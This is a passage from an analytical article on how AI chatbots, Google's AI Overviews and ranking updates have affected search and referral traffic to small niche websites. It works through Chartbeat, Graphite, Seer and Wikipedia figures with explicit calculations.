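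The October figure is almost certainly too low. Cloudflare identifies visits from ChatGPT by the referrer, which the browser sends to show what page a visitor came from. SEOmator also identifies these visits on its own website by a tag in the link. The share of them with a referrer fell from about half to almost none within a few weeks, while tagged visits from ChatGPT rose by 48% between September and October. *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* (Southern, 2026) also describes a measurement fault, but attributes it to links that open without their tags. Site owners who saw ChatGPT visits collapse that month should therefore check both referrers and tags, and may find some of the missing visits recorded as direct traffic.

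Some sites get a larger share of their visits from AI assistants than the average. SEOmator's site got 2.9% of its visits from them in October, but the company sells search marketing tools to people who are probably unusually keen on AI.

### Which sites receive the visits

ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to reference works, software tools, academic publishers and technical sites than Google does. Shi and colleagues found that ad-funded sites' share of ChatGPT referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google referrals. Most niche websites depend on advertising, but the gap for recipe or travel sites could be much smaller, because large social platforms are also ad-funded and ChatGPT sends them relatively few visitors.

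ChatGPT's referrals are less concentrated than Google's, which is somewhat better news for small sites. The largest destinations, such as Reddit and Amazon, get a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. Chartbeat's data also show that sites with practical advice on subjects such as gardening tend to receive more chatbot page views per article than news sites, although news sites receive more in total.

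Getting a larger share of ChatGPT's visits doesn't help a site much when ChatGPT sends so few in total. Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT and 31.5 million from Google, or about 187 from Google for every one from ChatGPT. Even a site whose share of ChatGPT's visits was five times its share of Google's would have received about 37 visits from Google for every one from ChatGPT. ChatGPT has grown since then, but the figures for 2026 don't suggest that it has closed a gap of that size.

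Marketing firms often reply that visitors from chatbots are worth more. Seer Interactive's *Study*, based on the agency's own clients in mid-2025, reports that 15.9% of visits from Perplexity, an AI search service, led to a conversion (an action the site wants, such as a purchase or an enquiry), compared with 9.77% of visits from organic search. Every chatbot in the data had a higher conversion rate than organic search on average, but in healthcare organic search did better.

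Arc Intermedia's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping Content Consumption and Search Behavior* reports the opposite conclusion from an analysis of nearly 1,000 online shops, in which ChatGPT visitors bought less often than organic search visitors and placed smaller orders. One possible reason is that people ask a chatbot for ideas and then check them through Google before they buy, so Google gets the credit for the sale.

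Both sets of figures concern businesses that sell something, but a niche site earns most of its money from page views. Suppose chatbots supply 1% of the invented baking site's 100,000 monthly page views. At an RPM of $20, those 1,000 page views earn $20. Commissions would add $5 at the average rate, or $8 if Seer's ratio for Perplexity applied. The site earns $2,800 a month, so even the higher commission makes little difference.

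### Pages crawled for each visit

Cloudflare also compares how much AI companies collect with how many visitors they send. It divides the number of web pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visits whose referrer names that company, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*. The 2025 figures below come from that article, and the 2026 figures come from SEOmator.

| Pages crawled per visit sent | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
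|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,065 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio fell mainly because its chatbot, Claude, began to search the web and show links. Perplexity's rose because the company crawled far more pages without a matching increase in visits. Much of the October rise in OpenAI's ratio is due to the missing referrers. Google's ratio is low because it includes ordinary search, so it does not measure how many people click through from an AI Overview or AI Mode.

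The ratios make the exchange look worse than it is. Visits from phone apps often carry no referrer, and Cloudflare can't tell how many it misses. Many crawlers also collect pages to train models, which gives readers no link to click. Training accounted for about 44% of requests from AI crawlers in October 2026. Crawling to answer questions, which could in principle produce more visits, grew from 2.6% of requests in January to 11.6% in October.

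PatronView, a small research database on charitable donors, found in its server logs that Anthropic's search crawler had fetched 35,000 pages for each visit sent back to the site, according to PPC Land. One site's logs can differ greatly from the average across a network.

The ratios are better evidence of how little traffic the companies return for the pages they take than of how much traffic sites lose to their products. A high ratio doesn't measure that loss, because a crawler might fetch an article a hundred times without using it, or fetch it once and use it in thousands of answers.

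### Whether to optimise pages for AI citation

Consultants now advise site owners to rewrite their pages so that chatbots will cite them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation, or GEO. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found no settled method for doing this, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA told the institute of "countless playbooks" that contradict one another.

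Success in earning chatbot citations is hard to measure because the same question can produce different answers and citations from one time to the next. The sources chatbots prefer also change. Wikipedia led for a time, followed by Reddit and YouTube. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. An owner who spent months earning citations could lose them suddenly without changing anything on the site.

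Citations may not bring visits. TollBit, which helps publishers track and charge AI crawlers, found that click-through rates from AI services fell in late 2025 even for publishers with licensing deals, according to Digiday. Eeman argues that citations could still make a publisher better known and help it negotiate with AI companies. That seems more useful to a large news organisation than to a hobby baker, who is unlikely to negotiate with them.

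Some indirect evidence suggests that appearing in AI answers is worth something. Zhao and Berman's *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) examines news publishers that blocked AI crawlers. The April 2026 revision puts their loss at about 7% of weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. Zhao and Berman attribute this mainly to people seeing the publisher's name less often in AI answers, and only to a lesser extent to lost clicks.

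If that explanation is right, the usual counts of chatbot visits miss some of the benefit, because a reader may see a site's name in an answer and later search for it on Google. But these were news publishers, and many were presumably already familiar to readers. The result also concerns the effect of disappearing from AI answers altogether, so a site that crawlers can already access might gain much less by rewriting its pages.

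Eeman sees one possible advantage for smaller outlets: a chatbot may cite them when few other sources can answer the question. This is a plausible reason to publish original results, such as a baker's own tests, but nobody appears to have checked whether it brings small sites more visitors.

No published study seems to have measured a small site's visits or income before and after it optimised for AI citation. A useful test would be to rewrite a random half of a site's articles and compare the two halves' tagged visits and earnings over several months. Marketing firms' success stories usually lack such a comparison, so growth in chatbot use could explain the results they describe.

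The possible gain is also small at present. If rewriting doubled the invented baking site's visits from chatbots, the site would earn about $25 to $28 more a month. That could justify adding clearer headings to a few popular articles, but hardly the cost of a consultant, unless being named in chatbots' answers also leads many people to look for the site themselves.

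## How much search traffic small sites have lost

Chatbots send so few visitors that a niche site's readership still depends mainly on traffic from Google. The two best-known estimates of how that traffic has changed differ widely. Chartbeat data published in March 2026 show that small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals. Graphite found that search traffic to 40,000 large American websites fell by 2.5% in a year.

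Both figures can be right, because they describe different websites over different periods. Chartbeat's figure is more relevant to a hobby site, though it probably comes mostly from small news outlets.

### Chartbeat's figures by size

Chartbeat groups its client websites by average daily page views and reports how far search referrals fell in each group. The monthly page views and yearly rates below are converted from its figures.

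| Publisher size | Page views a day | Page views a month | Fall in search referrals | Equivalent yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 30,000 to 300,000 | 60% | 37% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 300,000 to 3 million | 47% | 27% |
| Large | over 100,000 | over 3 million | 22% | 12% |

The last column assumes a steady decline over two years, the period that Axios gives. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) labels the same percentages "YoY" (year on year), which would make the decline much faster. Two years seems more likely, since Chartbeat's traffic chart runs from January 2024 to February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web*. But one year is possible, because page views across the whole network fell 34% from Google Search and 16% from Google Discover between December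 2024 and December 2025. Large sites presumably account for most of those page views, so a 22% fall for large sites in one year would also be consistent with these figures.

Chartbeat counts visits from Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps, as search traffic, although the feed's readers haven't searched for anything. This can hide a change in ordinary search. Search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news publishers in July 2025, about the same as in early 2019, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search*. But that share included Discover, which had become the main source of visits from Google. Chartbeat does not separate Discover from ordinary search for small publishers, so their ordinary search visits may have fallen by more or less than 60%.

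Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* describes the company's network as thousands of news and media sites, though it also includes some on food, gardening and hobbies. Chartbeat sells dashboards that show what readers are doing in real time, which a local newspaper needs more than a baking blog does. The network's small publishers are similar in size to niche sites, but many of them probably publish news instead.

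Chartbeat also doesn't say when it assigned each site to a size group. If it used recent page views, a site that shrank from 12,000 a day to 6,000 would count as small and add its loss to that group, while a small site that grew past 10,000 would leave it. This sorting could explain part of the gap between small and large publishers, but the effect would have to be strong to explain a gap of 60% against 22%. Padilla and colleagues found that chatbot adopters cut back most on little-visited sites, which also suggests that small sites are more exposed.

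### Graphite's count of large American sites

Graphite's *Debunking The Myth That Search Is Dying* estimates that US visits from all search engines were 2.5% lower in January to November 2025 than in February to December 2024, after adjusting for the leap day. It uses estimates from Similarweb, which models website traffic from tracked devices, internet providers' data and some sites' own measurements. The ten largest sites gained visits, as did many of the smaller ones in the sample, and most of the losses were among sites ranked between 100 and 10,000.

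The study's author, Ethan Smith, is chief executive of Graphite, a search marketing firm, and discloses a financial interest in arguing that search is a large channel and isn't shrinking. Chartbeat also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for keeping readers on a site, one of the remedies its report recommends.

Graphite tested Similarweb's estimates by comparing them, month by month, with eight websites' own records. The median correlation was 0.83 for worldwide traffic and 0.89 for US traffic, where 1 means the two series rose and fell in perfect proportion. But correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. If a site's real visits fell steadily by 50% and Similarweb's estimate fell steadily by 5%, the correlation would still be 1. The sample of eight sites is also small, and Graphite itself criticises other studies for relying on fewer than 20.

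### Why the two figures differ

Most of Chartbeat's small publishers are too small for Graphite's sample, in which every site has at least 100,000 US visits a month. The "smaller" sites that gained search traffic in Graphite's data are small only compared with Amazon or Wikipedia. At 1.25 page views per visit, the ratio for the invented baking site, 100,000 visits a month is 125,000 page views, or about 4,200 a day. A site in the upper part of Chartbeat's small group could qualify if all its readers were American, but if half of them lived elsewhere, it would need about 8,300 page views a day. The baking site, with 80,000 visits a month, would not qualify.

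Chartbeat's medium and large publishers also lost far more than 2.5%, even though many of them are big enough for Graphite's list. The kind of site matters more here than its size. Graphite's sample includes shops, streaming services and government departments as well as publishers. Many people reach such sites by typing their names into Google, and each click on the unpaid result counts as search traffic. Agarwal and Sen detected no effect of AI summaries on searches for a particular website. Two of the sites with the largest gains in Graphite's data were Prime Video and ChatGPT, neither of which is a publisher.

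Graphite's total also gives the most weight to the busiest sites. If the largest sites received 80% of all search visits and gained 3%, while the rest lost 25%, the total would fall by just 2.6%, even though nearly every site had lost a quarter of its search traffic. Growth at new sites can also hide losses. Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026) reports that visits of all kinds to the world's 1,000 biggest sites rose 1.8% in the year to November 2025, but fell 1.6% excluding sites less than five years old.

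Timing accounts for more of the difference. Graphite compared averages over eleven months, whereas Chartbeat's 34% fall in Google Search page views compares one December with the next. Chartbeat says the decline was steepest after the middle of 2025. Suppose a group of sites gets 100 search visits every month through June 2025, and then the number falls by the same amount each month to 66 in December. Comparing the two Decembers gives a fall of 34%. Graphite's method gives a fall of 8%, because the average for January to November 2025 includes six months before the decline began.

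Estimates for single sites have the same problem. Graphite estimated that Digital Trends, a technology site, lost 68% of its search visits, while Growtika, a marketing agency, estimated a 97% loss from the site's best month to January 2026.

The starting month can matter just as much. Tobitt (2026), *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that Google Search referrals to more than 2,500 publisher websites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but by only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, referrals must have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. Visits to the top US news sites also peaked that month, according to Similarweb data in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. Some of the later decline was therefore a return to normal, though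 the election can't account for much of the fall between the two Decembers.

The two data sets give much closer results for similar sites. The large publishers in Chartbeat's data lost the equivalent of 12% a year, if the two-year reading is correct, and Graphite found that news sites lost more than 10%.

In Chartbeat's data, smaller sites had worse losses, but many sites near the bottom of Graphite's list grew. The growing sites may be shops, which did better than publishers. Graphite may also have chosen its 40,000 sites by their traffic at the end of the period. In that case, a site that fell from 150,000 visits a month to 50,000 would have dropped off the list, and a growing site would have replaced it. Tracking a fixed list of sites from early 2024, including those that later closed, would resolve the disagreement, but neither company has published such a comparison.

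Neither data set separates the effect of AI answers from other causes, such as ranking updates.

### Losses by subject

Graphite also found that search traffic to news, health, cooking and entertainment sites fell by more than 10%. Traffic in every other category fell by less or grew, with gains for clothing, shopping and marketplaces. Several homework-help and course sites were among those that lost the most traffic.

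This fits the experimental evidence fairly well, because AI summaries reduced clicks when people wanted to learn something and had no detectable effect when they wanted to buy. But it isn't a clean test, because news and entertainment traffic depends on the year's events, and 2025 had fewer major elections than 2024.

The cooking figure is the closest available comparison for the baking site, but it covers only recipe sites with at least 100,000 US visits a month, and as a category total it depends mostly on the largest of them. It also stops in November 2025, so it includes only a few months of the steep decline that Chartbeat recorded. A small recipe site could easily have lost much more than 10% by late 2026, but Chartbeat doesn't break down search losses by subject, so the 60% figure can't show how food or hobby sites have done.

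### The decline in 2026

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat data that Abu-Fadel reports. This was twice as steep as the decline a year earlier, so the earlier decline was about 20%. After both declines, these publishers receive about 48 visits from Google Search for every 100 they received in July 2024. Media leaders had expected a slower decline. The 280 surveyed for a report published in January 2026 forecast an average loss of 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

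Chartbeat's quarterly data also show a decline, with search supplying 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). The share fell in eight of the other nine regions and rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%.

A lower share doesn't by itself prove that search sent fewer page views, as Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. The share would also fall if other sources grew. To convert it into a loss, the change in total page views is needed:

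fall in search page views = 1 − (new share / old share) × (new total / old total)

Chartbeat describes total traffic across its network as steady. If that holds for North America, search traffic there fell by 1 − 12/21, or 43%. The fall would be 37% if total traffic had grown by 10%, and 49% if it had shrunk by 10%. All three figures are near the 40% fall that Chartbeat reported for Google Search.

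Most of the North American decline happened within six months. Search's share was 21% in the third quarter of 2025, 16% in the fourth and 13% in the first quarter of 2026, and it has hardly moved since. The fastest losses may be over, although a further drop from 13% to 12% would still cut search traffic by about 8% if the total is steady.

Large publishers have also lost traffic over the past year, so the gap between small and large sites in Chartbeat's March data may have narrowed. Ziff Davis, which owns technology, gaming and health sites, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The 50 biggest US news sites had 37% fewer total visits in July 2026 than two years before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*). Chartbeat does not appear to have published a newer breakdown by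 size.

Nobody seems to have published late-2026 figures for search visits to small sites outside news. The nearest substitute comes from SparkToro, an audience research company, which used Similarweb's estimates to track visits from all sources to the world's million most visited websites. Total visits to these sites peaked in early 2022 and were 12.2% lower by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026). SparkToro also reports the share of visits that went to each group of sites, which can be used to calculate the most that each group's visits could have fallen. The actual falls may be smaller, because the shares start one quarter before the peak.

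| Rank by traffic | Share of visits, late 2021 | Share of visits, third quarter of 2026 | Largest possible fall in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 22.5% | 24.4% | 5% |
| 11 to 100 | 10.8% | 11.8% | 4% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 26.3% | 25.9% | 14% |
| 5,001 to 100,000 | 26.7% | 25.1% | 17% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 13.7% | 12.8% | 18% |

The bottom group probably includes many niche sites. Its visits fell by at most 18% in nearly five years, a much smaller drop than Chartbeat's 60%. However, each group contains whichever sites hold those ranks at the time. When a hobby site loses its readers and drops out of the top million, another site takes its place, and the group's total hardly changes. The table therefore shows how much traffic sites of that size receive, but gives little information about what happened to the sites that were in the group in 2021. It also excludes visits inside apps.

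### From lost search visits to a smaller audience

A site that loses 60% of its search visits doesn't lose 60% of its audience unless every visitor comes from search. If visits from other sources stay the same:

total loss = search share × search loss

If the baking site gets 60% of its visits from search and loses 60% of those, it loses 36% of all its visits (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The next table applies Chartbeat's three percentages to sites that depend on search to different degrees.

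| Share of visits from search | 22% search loss | 47% search loss | 60% search loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 40% | 9% | 19% | 24% |
| 60% | 13% | 28% | 36% |
| 80% | 18% | 38% | 48% |

This is why publishers as a whole can lose so much search traffic without a collapse in readership. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell about 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which Chartbeat considers a normal fluctuation after an election year. Like Graphite's total, Chartbeat's mostly reflects large sites, since one site with 500,000 page views a day counts as much as a hundred sites with 5,000 each. Chartbeat doesn't give the change in total page views for small publishers.

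Chartbeat also argues that other sources are replacing the lost search traffic. One is internal traffic, page views that begin with a click on another page of the same site. On news and media sites, its share rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to 41% from November 2025. But a share can rise because other traffic has fallen. If those sites' total page views fell by 6%, as the network's did, internal page views grew by only about 1%. The evidence is better for what Chartbeat calls dark social, visits from emails, apps and private messages that carry no referrer. Its share rose from 7% to 10%, which implies growth of about a third on the same assumption. Some of these visits may come from chatbots' apps.

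The formula underestimates the loss if the search share is based on page views as Chartbeat counts them. Suppose 48,000 of the baking site's 80,000 monthly visits come from search, and visitors from every source read 1.25 pages on average. The site has 100,000 page views, of which Chartbeat would count 48,000 as search, 32,000 as other sources and 20,000 as internal. Search appears to supply 48% of page views, so a 60% drop in search traffic would appear to reduce page views by 29%. The actual reduction would be 36%, because people who no longer arrive from search don't go on to a second page either. The formula should therefore use the share of visits that began with a search.

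Growth elsewhere can make up for the loss, but how much growth a site needs depends heavily on its search share:

growth needed in other visits = (search share × search loss) / (1 − search share)

A publisher that gets 21% of its visits from search and loses 43% of those search visits needs about 11% more visits from other sources to make up the loss. An organisation with an app and a well-known name could achieve that. Le Monde, the French newspaper, says its audience has not fallen since AI Overviews launched in France, though growth in its app traffic and subscriptions makes the effect on search hard to see (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). The baking site, which gets 60% of its visits from search and loses 60% of those, would need 90% more visits from other sources.

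## How much of the loss is due to AI answers

Many small sites had lost much of their search traffic before AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024. Google changed its ranking systems several times around that time, and each change moved visitors from some sites to others. Blaming AI for a site's entire loss of visits between 2023 and 2026 will therefore often overstate AI's effect.

### Updates that came before AI Overviews

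In August 2022, Google (2022) announced the first "helpful content update". It added a machine-learning classifier that identifies sites with a lot of material of little use to searchers. Every page on such a site, including the good ones, becomes less likely to rank well. A baking site with 50 careful bread recipes and 500 thin articles about kitchen gadgets could lose its ranking for the bread recipes too. Removing the thin articles could help, but the penalty might take months to lift.

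The third of these updates began on 14 September 2023 and did far more damage. Many sites lost over half their search visibility that year, according to *Google's Helpful Content Update & Ranking System* (Ray, 2024). Visibility is the search data firm Sistrix's estimate of how prominently a site ranks. It doesn't count clicks, so a fall is evidence that Google ranked the site lower, not that people read a summary and stayed on the results page.

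A broader update followed on 5 March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes changes to several core ranking systems and says that Google no longer relies on a single signal of helpfulness. Owners who had lost traffic in September hoped the update would restore it. Two weeks later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe checked more than 200 of the affected sites and found that none had recovered, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

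Ray followed about 400 sites that lost visibility in September and lost more in March. Many had intrusive advertising, copied photographs or machine-written articles, but some belonged to travel bloggers who had visited the places they wrote about. Ray calls these bloggers collateral damage. Both lists contain only sites that lost visibility, so they can't show what proportion of small sites the updates hit.

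Google had tested AI summaries on some users by then, but most searchers had never seen one. The search consultant Marie Haynes advises owners that a sharp drop starting between 14 and 18 September 2023 was very likely caused by the helpful content signal. For news publishers, the decline may have begun even earlier. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses a statistical test for sudden changes in traffic and finds the main ones in early 2023. That rules out AI Overviews as the original cause, though AI may have had other effects, since ChatGPT was already available.

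### Later updates, forums and large brands

Google's next large update ran from 15 August to 3 September 2024. Google's *What to know about our August 2024 core update* (2024) says the company had listened to creators' feedback and wanted to show useful work from small and independent sites. Search Engine Roundtable reported that 88 of the roughly 400 sites Gabe was tracking later gained at least 20% in visibility. A few recovered fully, but many rose and then fell again, and most didn't improve.

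A 20% gain is also small for a site that has lost most of its traffic. A site that fell from 100 visits to 20 and then gained 20% has 24. In late 2024, its owner might see AI Overviews at the top of the search results and blame them for a loss that mostly happened the year before.

While small sites fell, Reddit and some large brands rose. Zyppy's *SEOs need to rethink “over-optimization”* compares 50 sites that gained or lost traffic after updates from 2023 onwards, and finds that product makers and community sites did well while information sites funded by advertising and commissions did badly. The sample is small and the study shows only correlations. Google says that people increasingly want forums, videos and first-hand views, so some of this shift may reflect what searchers prefer. Whatever the cause, the baking site's article ranks lower when discussion threads move above it.

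AI summaries may have contributed to Reddit's rise. They often cite Reddit, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. The growth of forums therefore can't simply be counted as a cause unrelated to AI.

The pattern changed somewhat in 2026. Aleyda Solis' *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* finds that directories, aggregators and quick-answer sites lost visibility in the update of 27 March to 8 April, while established brands, institutions, specialist sites and dominant platforms gained it. TechWyse's *Google’s March 2026 Core Update Pulled Organic Visibility Away From Aggregators* describes another analysis in which platforms for user-written content also lost visibility. Another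 core update ran from 21 May to 2 June. These analyses cover the sites with the largest changes, so they are of limited use for judging the effect on a typical hobby blog. However, a specialist site could have gained from an update in the same months that AI summaries were reducing its clicks.

Social networks that show fewer links can reduce a site's total visits but not its search referrals, so they can't explain the search losses that Chartbeat measured. They may still have reduced visits to sites such as the travel blog Dangerous Business, whose owner describes its decline in *How Google and AI are Killing Travel Blogs Like Mine*. Its visits from Google fell by a third, from over 1.3 million in 2023 to about 870,000 in 2024. Google supplied roughly 75% of all visits in both years, so visits from everywhere else must also have fallen by about a third. This could be because the blog reached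 fewer people on social networks, or because fewer people found it through Google and later came back. Nobody seems to have measured how much niche sites in general have lost because social networks show fewer links.

### Wikipedia in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan separated the effect of AI Overviews from most of these other causes by comparing search visits to the same Wikipedia articles in different languages, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google launched the summaries in the US in May 2024 but did not show them by default in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. Ranking updates and changes in interest in a subject cancel out if they affect both editions equally.

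The table shows average monthly visits per article from search engines. The English averages differ slightly because the researchers matched English articles separately with 499,927 German ones and 530,873 French ones.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
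| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The estimated effect is:

(English after / English before) / (German after / German before) − 1

This calculation gives a fall of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, both of which match the results of the researchers' statistical model. The English edition's total fall after the launch was nearly 16%, so attributing all of it to the summaries would give them about three times the effect that the comparison supports.

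These figures come from the version of 27 October 2026. An earlier version, which Xu and colleagues, among others, still cite, put the fall at about 15%.

The estimate depends on which language is used for comparison. In a separate comparison covering only May to July 2024, English visits fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese visits, which rose slightly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider German and French better comparisons because the Japanese edition's audience differs more from the English one. The data begin only five months before the launch, so they can't show whether English readers' searches normally fall more than German readers' between winter and summer. The researchers found no sign of an effect when they repeated the analysis with a false launch date in March. But their result would no longer be clearly negative if unrelated monthly changes after the launch were much more than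 a third the size of the largest one before it.

### Why Wikipedia's loss looks small

Much of English Wikipedia's audience couldn't have seen an AI Overview during most of the study. Readers outside the US didn't have AI Overviews at first, some people used other search engines, and Google showed them for only some queries. The study also counts all of May as after the launch. These factors mix unaffected visits with affected ones and pull the average effect towards zero.

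If American readers accounted for the entire fall, and for 40% of visits from search, their visits from search fell by about 12% to 14% (4.82% / 0.40 and 5.45% / 0.40). That is much closer to the fall of 16% to 19% across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, run when summaries were more common. This calculation probably overstates the fall for Americans, since Google extended summaries to other countries in the second half of 2024. Still, a fall of 5% in Wikipedia's total doesn't contradict a fall of 40% on searches that show a summary.

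Wikipedia also differs from a niche site in ways that could make its losses larger or smaller. Its short factual passages are easy to summarise, so it might lose more clicks than a long first-hand account of baking would. But it ranks near the top for a huge number of searches, AI summaries cite it often, and many people look for it by name. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that less distinctive publishers may have lost more, but they can't test this in their study, and the period they cover ends before Google began showing summaries on many more searches.

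### Older answer boxes

Graphite argues that AI Overviews have done less damage than their effect on clicks suggests, because many of them replaced featured snippets, which also reduced clicks. A featured snippet is a box in which Google quotes an answer from one website. Graphite says Google had previously shown one in 80% of the cases where an AI Overview now appears.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Graphite's other figures. Graphite reports that AI Overviews appear on 30% of searches and that the old snippets appeared on 20%. If both percentages describe the same set of searches, at most two thirds of the searches that now show an AI Overview could have shown a snippet before.

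The argument itself is sound, however. Agarwal and Sen's experiment compares a summary with no summary, not with the older snippet. Suppose a results page sends websites 100 clicks when it has neither, 80 when it has a snippet, and 60 when it has a summary. Replacing the snippet with a summary would then reduce clicks by 25%, not 40%. The experiment's average may therefore overstate how much clicks have fallen since 2023 on searches that used to show a snippet. A site that Google used to quote in the snippet could have lost more than this average, since it had the only link in the box and now shares the summary with several other sources.

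### Falling clicks on searches without a summary

Seer Interactive reported in November 2025 that its clients were also losing clicks on searches without an AI Overview. The study followed 3,119 informational queries and sorted them by whether they showed one in September 2025. Click rates here are clicks per appearance of the client's page in the results.

| Queries | Click rate, June 2024 | Click rate, September 2025 | Fall |
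|---|---|---|---|
| With a summary by September 2025 | 1.76% | 0.61% | 65% |
| Without a summary | 2.74% | 1.62% | 41% |

(Seer gives the first fall as 61%, but its monthly rates imply 65%.) Summaries can't have directly caused the second group's loss, because those pages had none. If the same unknown causes affected both groups equally, the additional fall on queries with summaries was 1 − 0.35/0.59, or about 41%. This is close to the average effect in the randomised experiment. The match may be partly luck, since Seer's clients are not a random sample of websites, but it suggests that the summaries explain only part of the 65%.

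Queries that later showed a summary already had a lower click rate in June 2024. Seer takes this as evidence that Google adds summaries to searches that never produced many clicks. The evidence is imperfect because AI Overviews had launched a month earlier, and some of these queries may already have shown a summary.

The 41% fall looks less general in light of Seer Interactive's next study, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 5.47 million queries from 53 brands. It finds that the click rate for queries without a summary rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. Seer suggests that summaries have absorbed the people who want a quick answer, leaving searchers who are more likely to click. But the study labels each query by its most recent results page and applies that label to every month, so queries didn't leave the no-summary group as Google gave them summaries.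 The studies may differ because of their choice of queries or because of how Google counts impressions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Continue To Drive CTR Downwards* notes that a change to a setting for loading 100 results at once may have affected the 2025 figures.

The newer study still contains evidence of other causes. Click rates fell during 2025 on commercial queries without a summary, and only about 8% of commercial queries showed one. Seer concludes that something else is reducing clicks on those queries but does not identify it.

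### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Google said on 6 August 2025 that its total organic clicks to websites were stable compared with a year earlier. It also said it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly return to the results. It dismissed reports of dramatic losses as based on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that predated its AI features.

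The last objection is fair to some extent, given what happened to small sites in September 2023. But Google published no figures with its statement, as Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* points out. Google also didn't say which months it compared. If it compared mid-2025 with mid-2024, AI Overviews were already available in the US in both periods, so a stable total wouldn't show the launch's effect. The statement also came before most of the steep fall that Chartbeat recorded for publishers between July 2025 and July 2026.

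Small publishers could have lost a great deal even if the total was stable. Search consultants said in *Google told to 'stop the BS'* (Tobitt, 2025) that any stability mostly benefits the major players.

If people search more, total clicks could hold steady even as each search produces fewer. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews lead to over 10% more queries of the types that show them, according to Search Engine Journal. With 10% more searches and 39.8% fewer clicks on each, websites would still receive about 34% fewer clicks from those searches (1.10 × 0.602 = 0.66). Those searches would have to increase by 66% to make up the loss. Across all searches, where clicks per search fall by about 16%, a 19% increase would be enough.

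### How large a loss summaries could explain

Some owners report losing 70% or 80% of their search visits. The experiment offers a rough check on whether AI Overviews could be responsible. If every search that leads to a site now showed an AI Overview, and each had the average effect, the site would lose about 40% of its search visits. A loss of 70% or 80% therefore means that AI Overviews reduce clicks on that site's searches by much more than average, that something else has also reduced its visits, or both.

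Losses from different causes multiply, because the second cause acts only on the visits that remain after the first. If *L* is the total loss and *A* is the part of all visits that summaries removed, the other causes must have removed this share of what was left:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *L*) / (1 − *A*)

The next table gives *R* for three total losses. In the first three rows, *A* is the overall fall calculated earlier for an average desktop user's searches, for questions, and for questions beginning with "how", respectively.

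| Searches leading to the site | Loss from summaries | Further loss needed to reach 60% | To reach 70% | To reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mix, 42% with a summary | 16% | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| Questions, 65% with a summary | 24% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| "How" questions, 84% with a summary | 32% | 41% | 56% | 71% |
| All with a summary | 40% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Even in the last row, a site that lost 80% of its traffic would need to have lost two thirds of what remained to other causes. The figures in the first column are also high for 2024, when Google showed fewer summaries than it does now.

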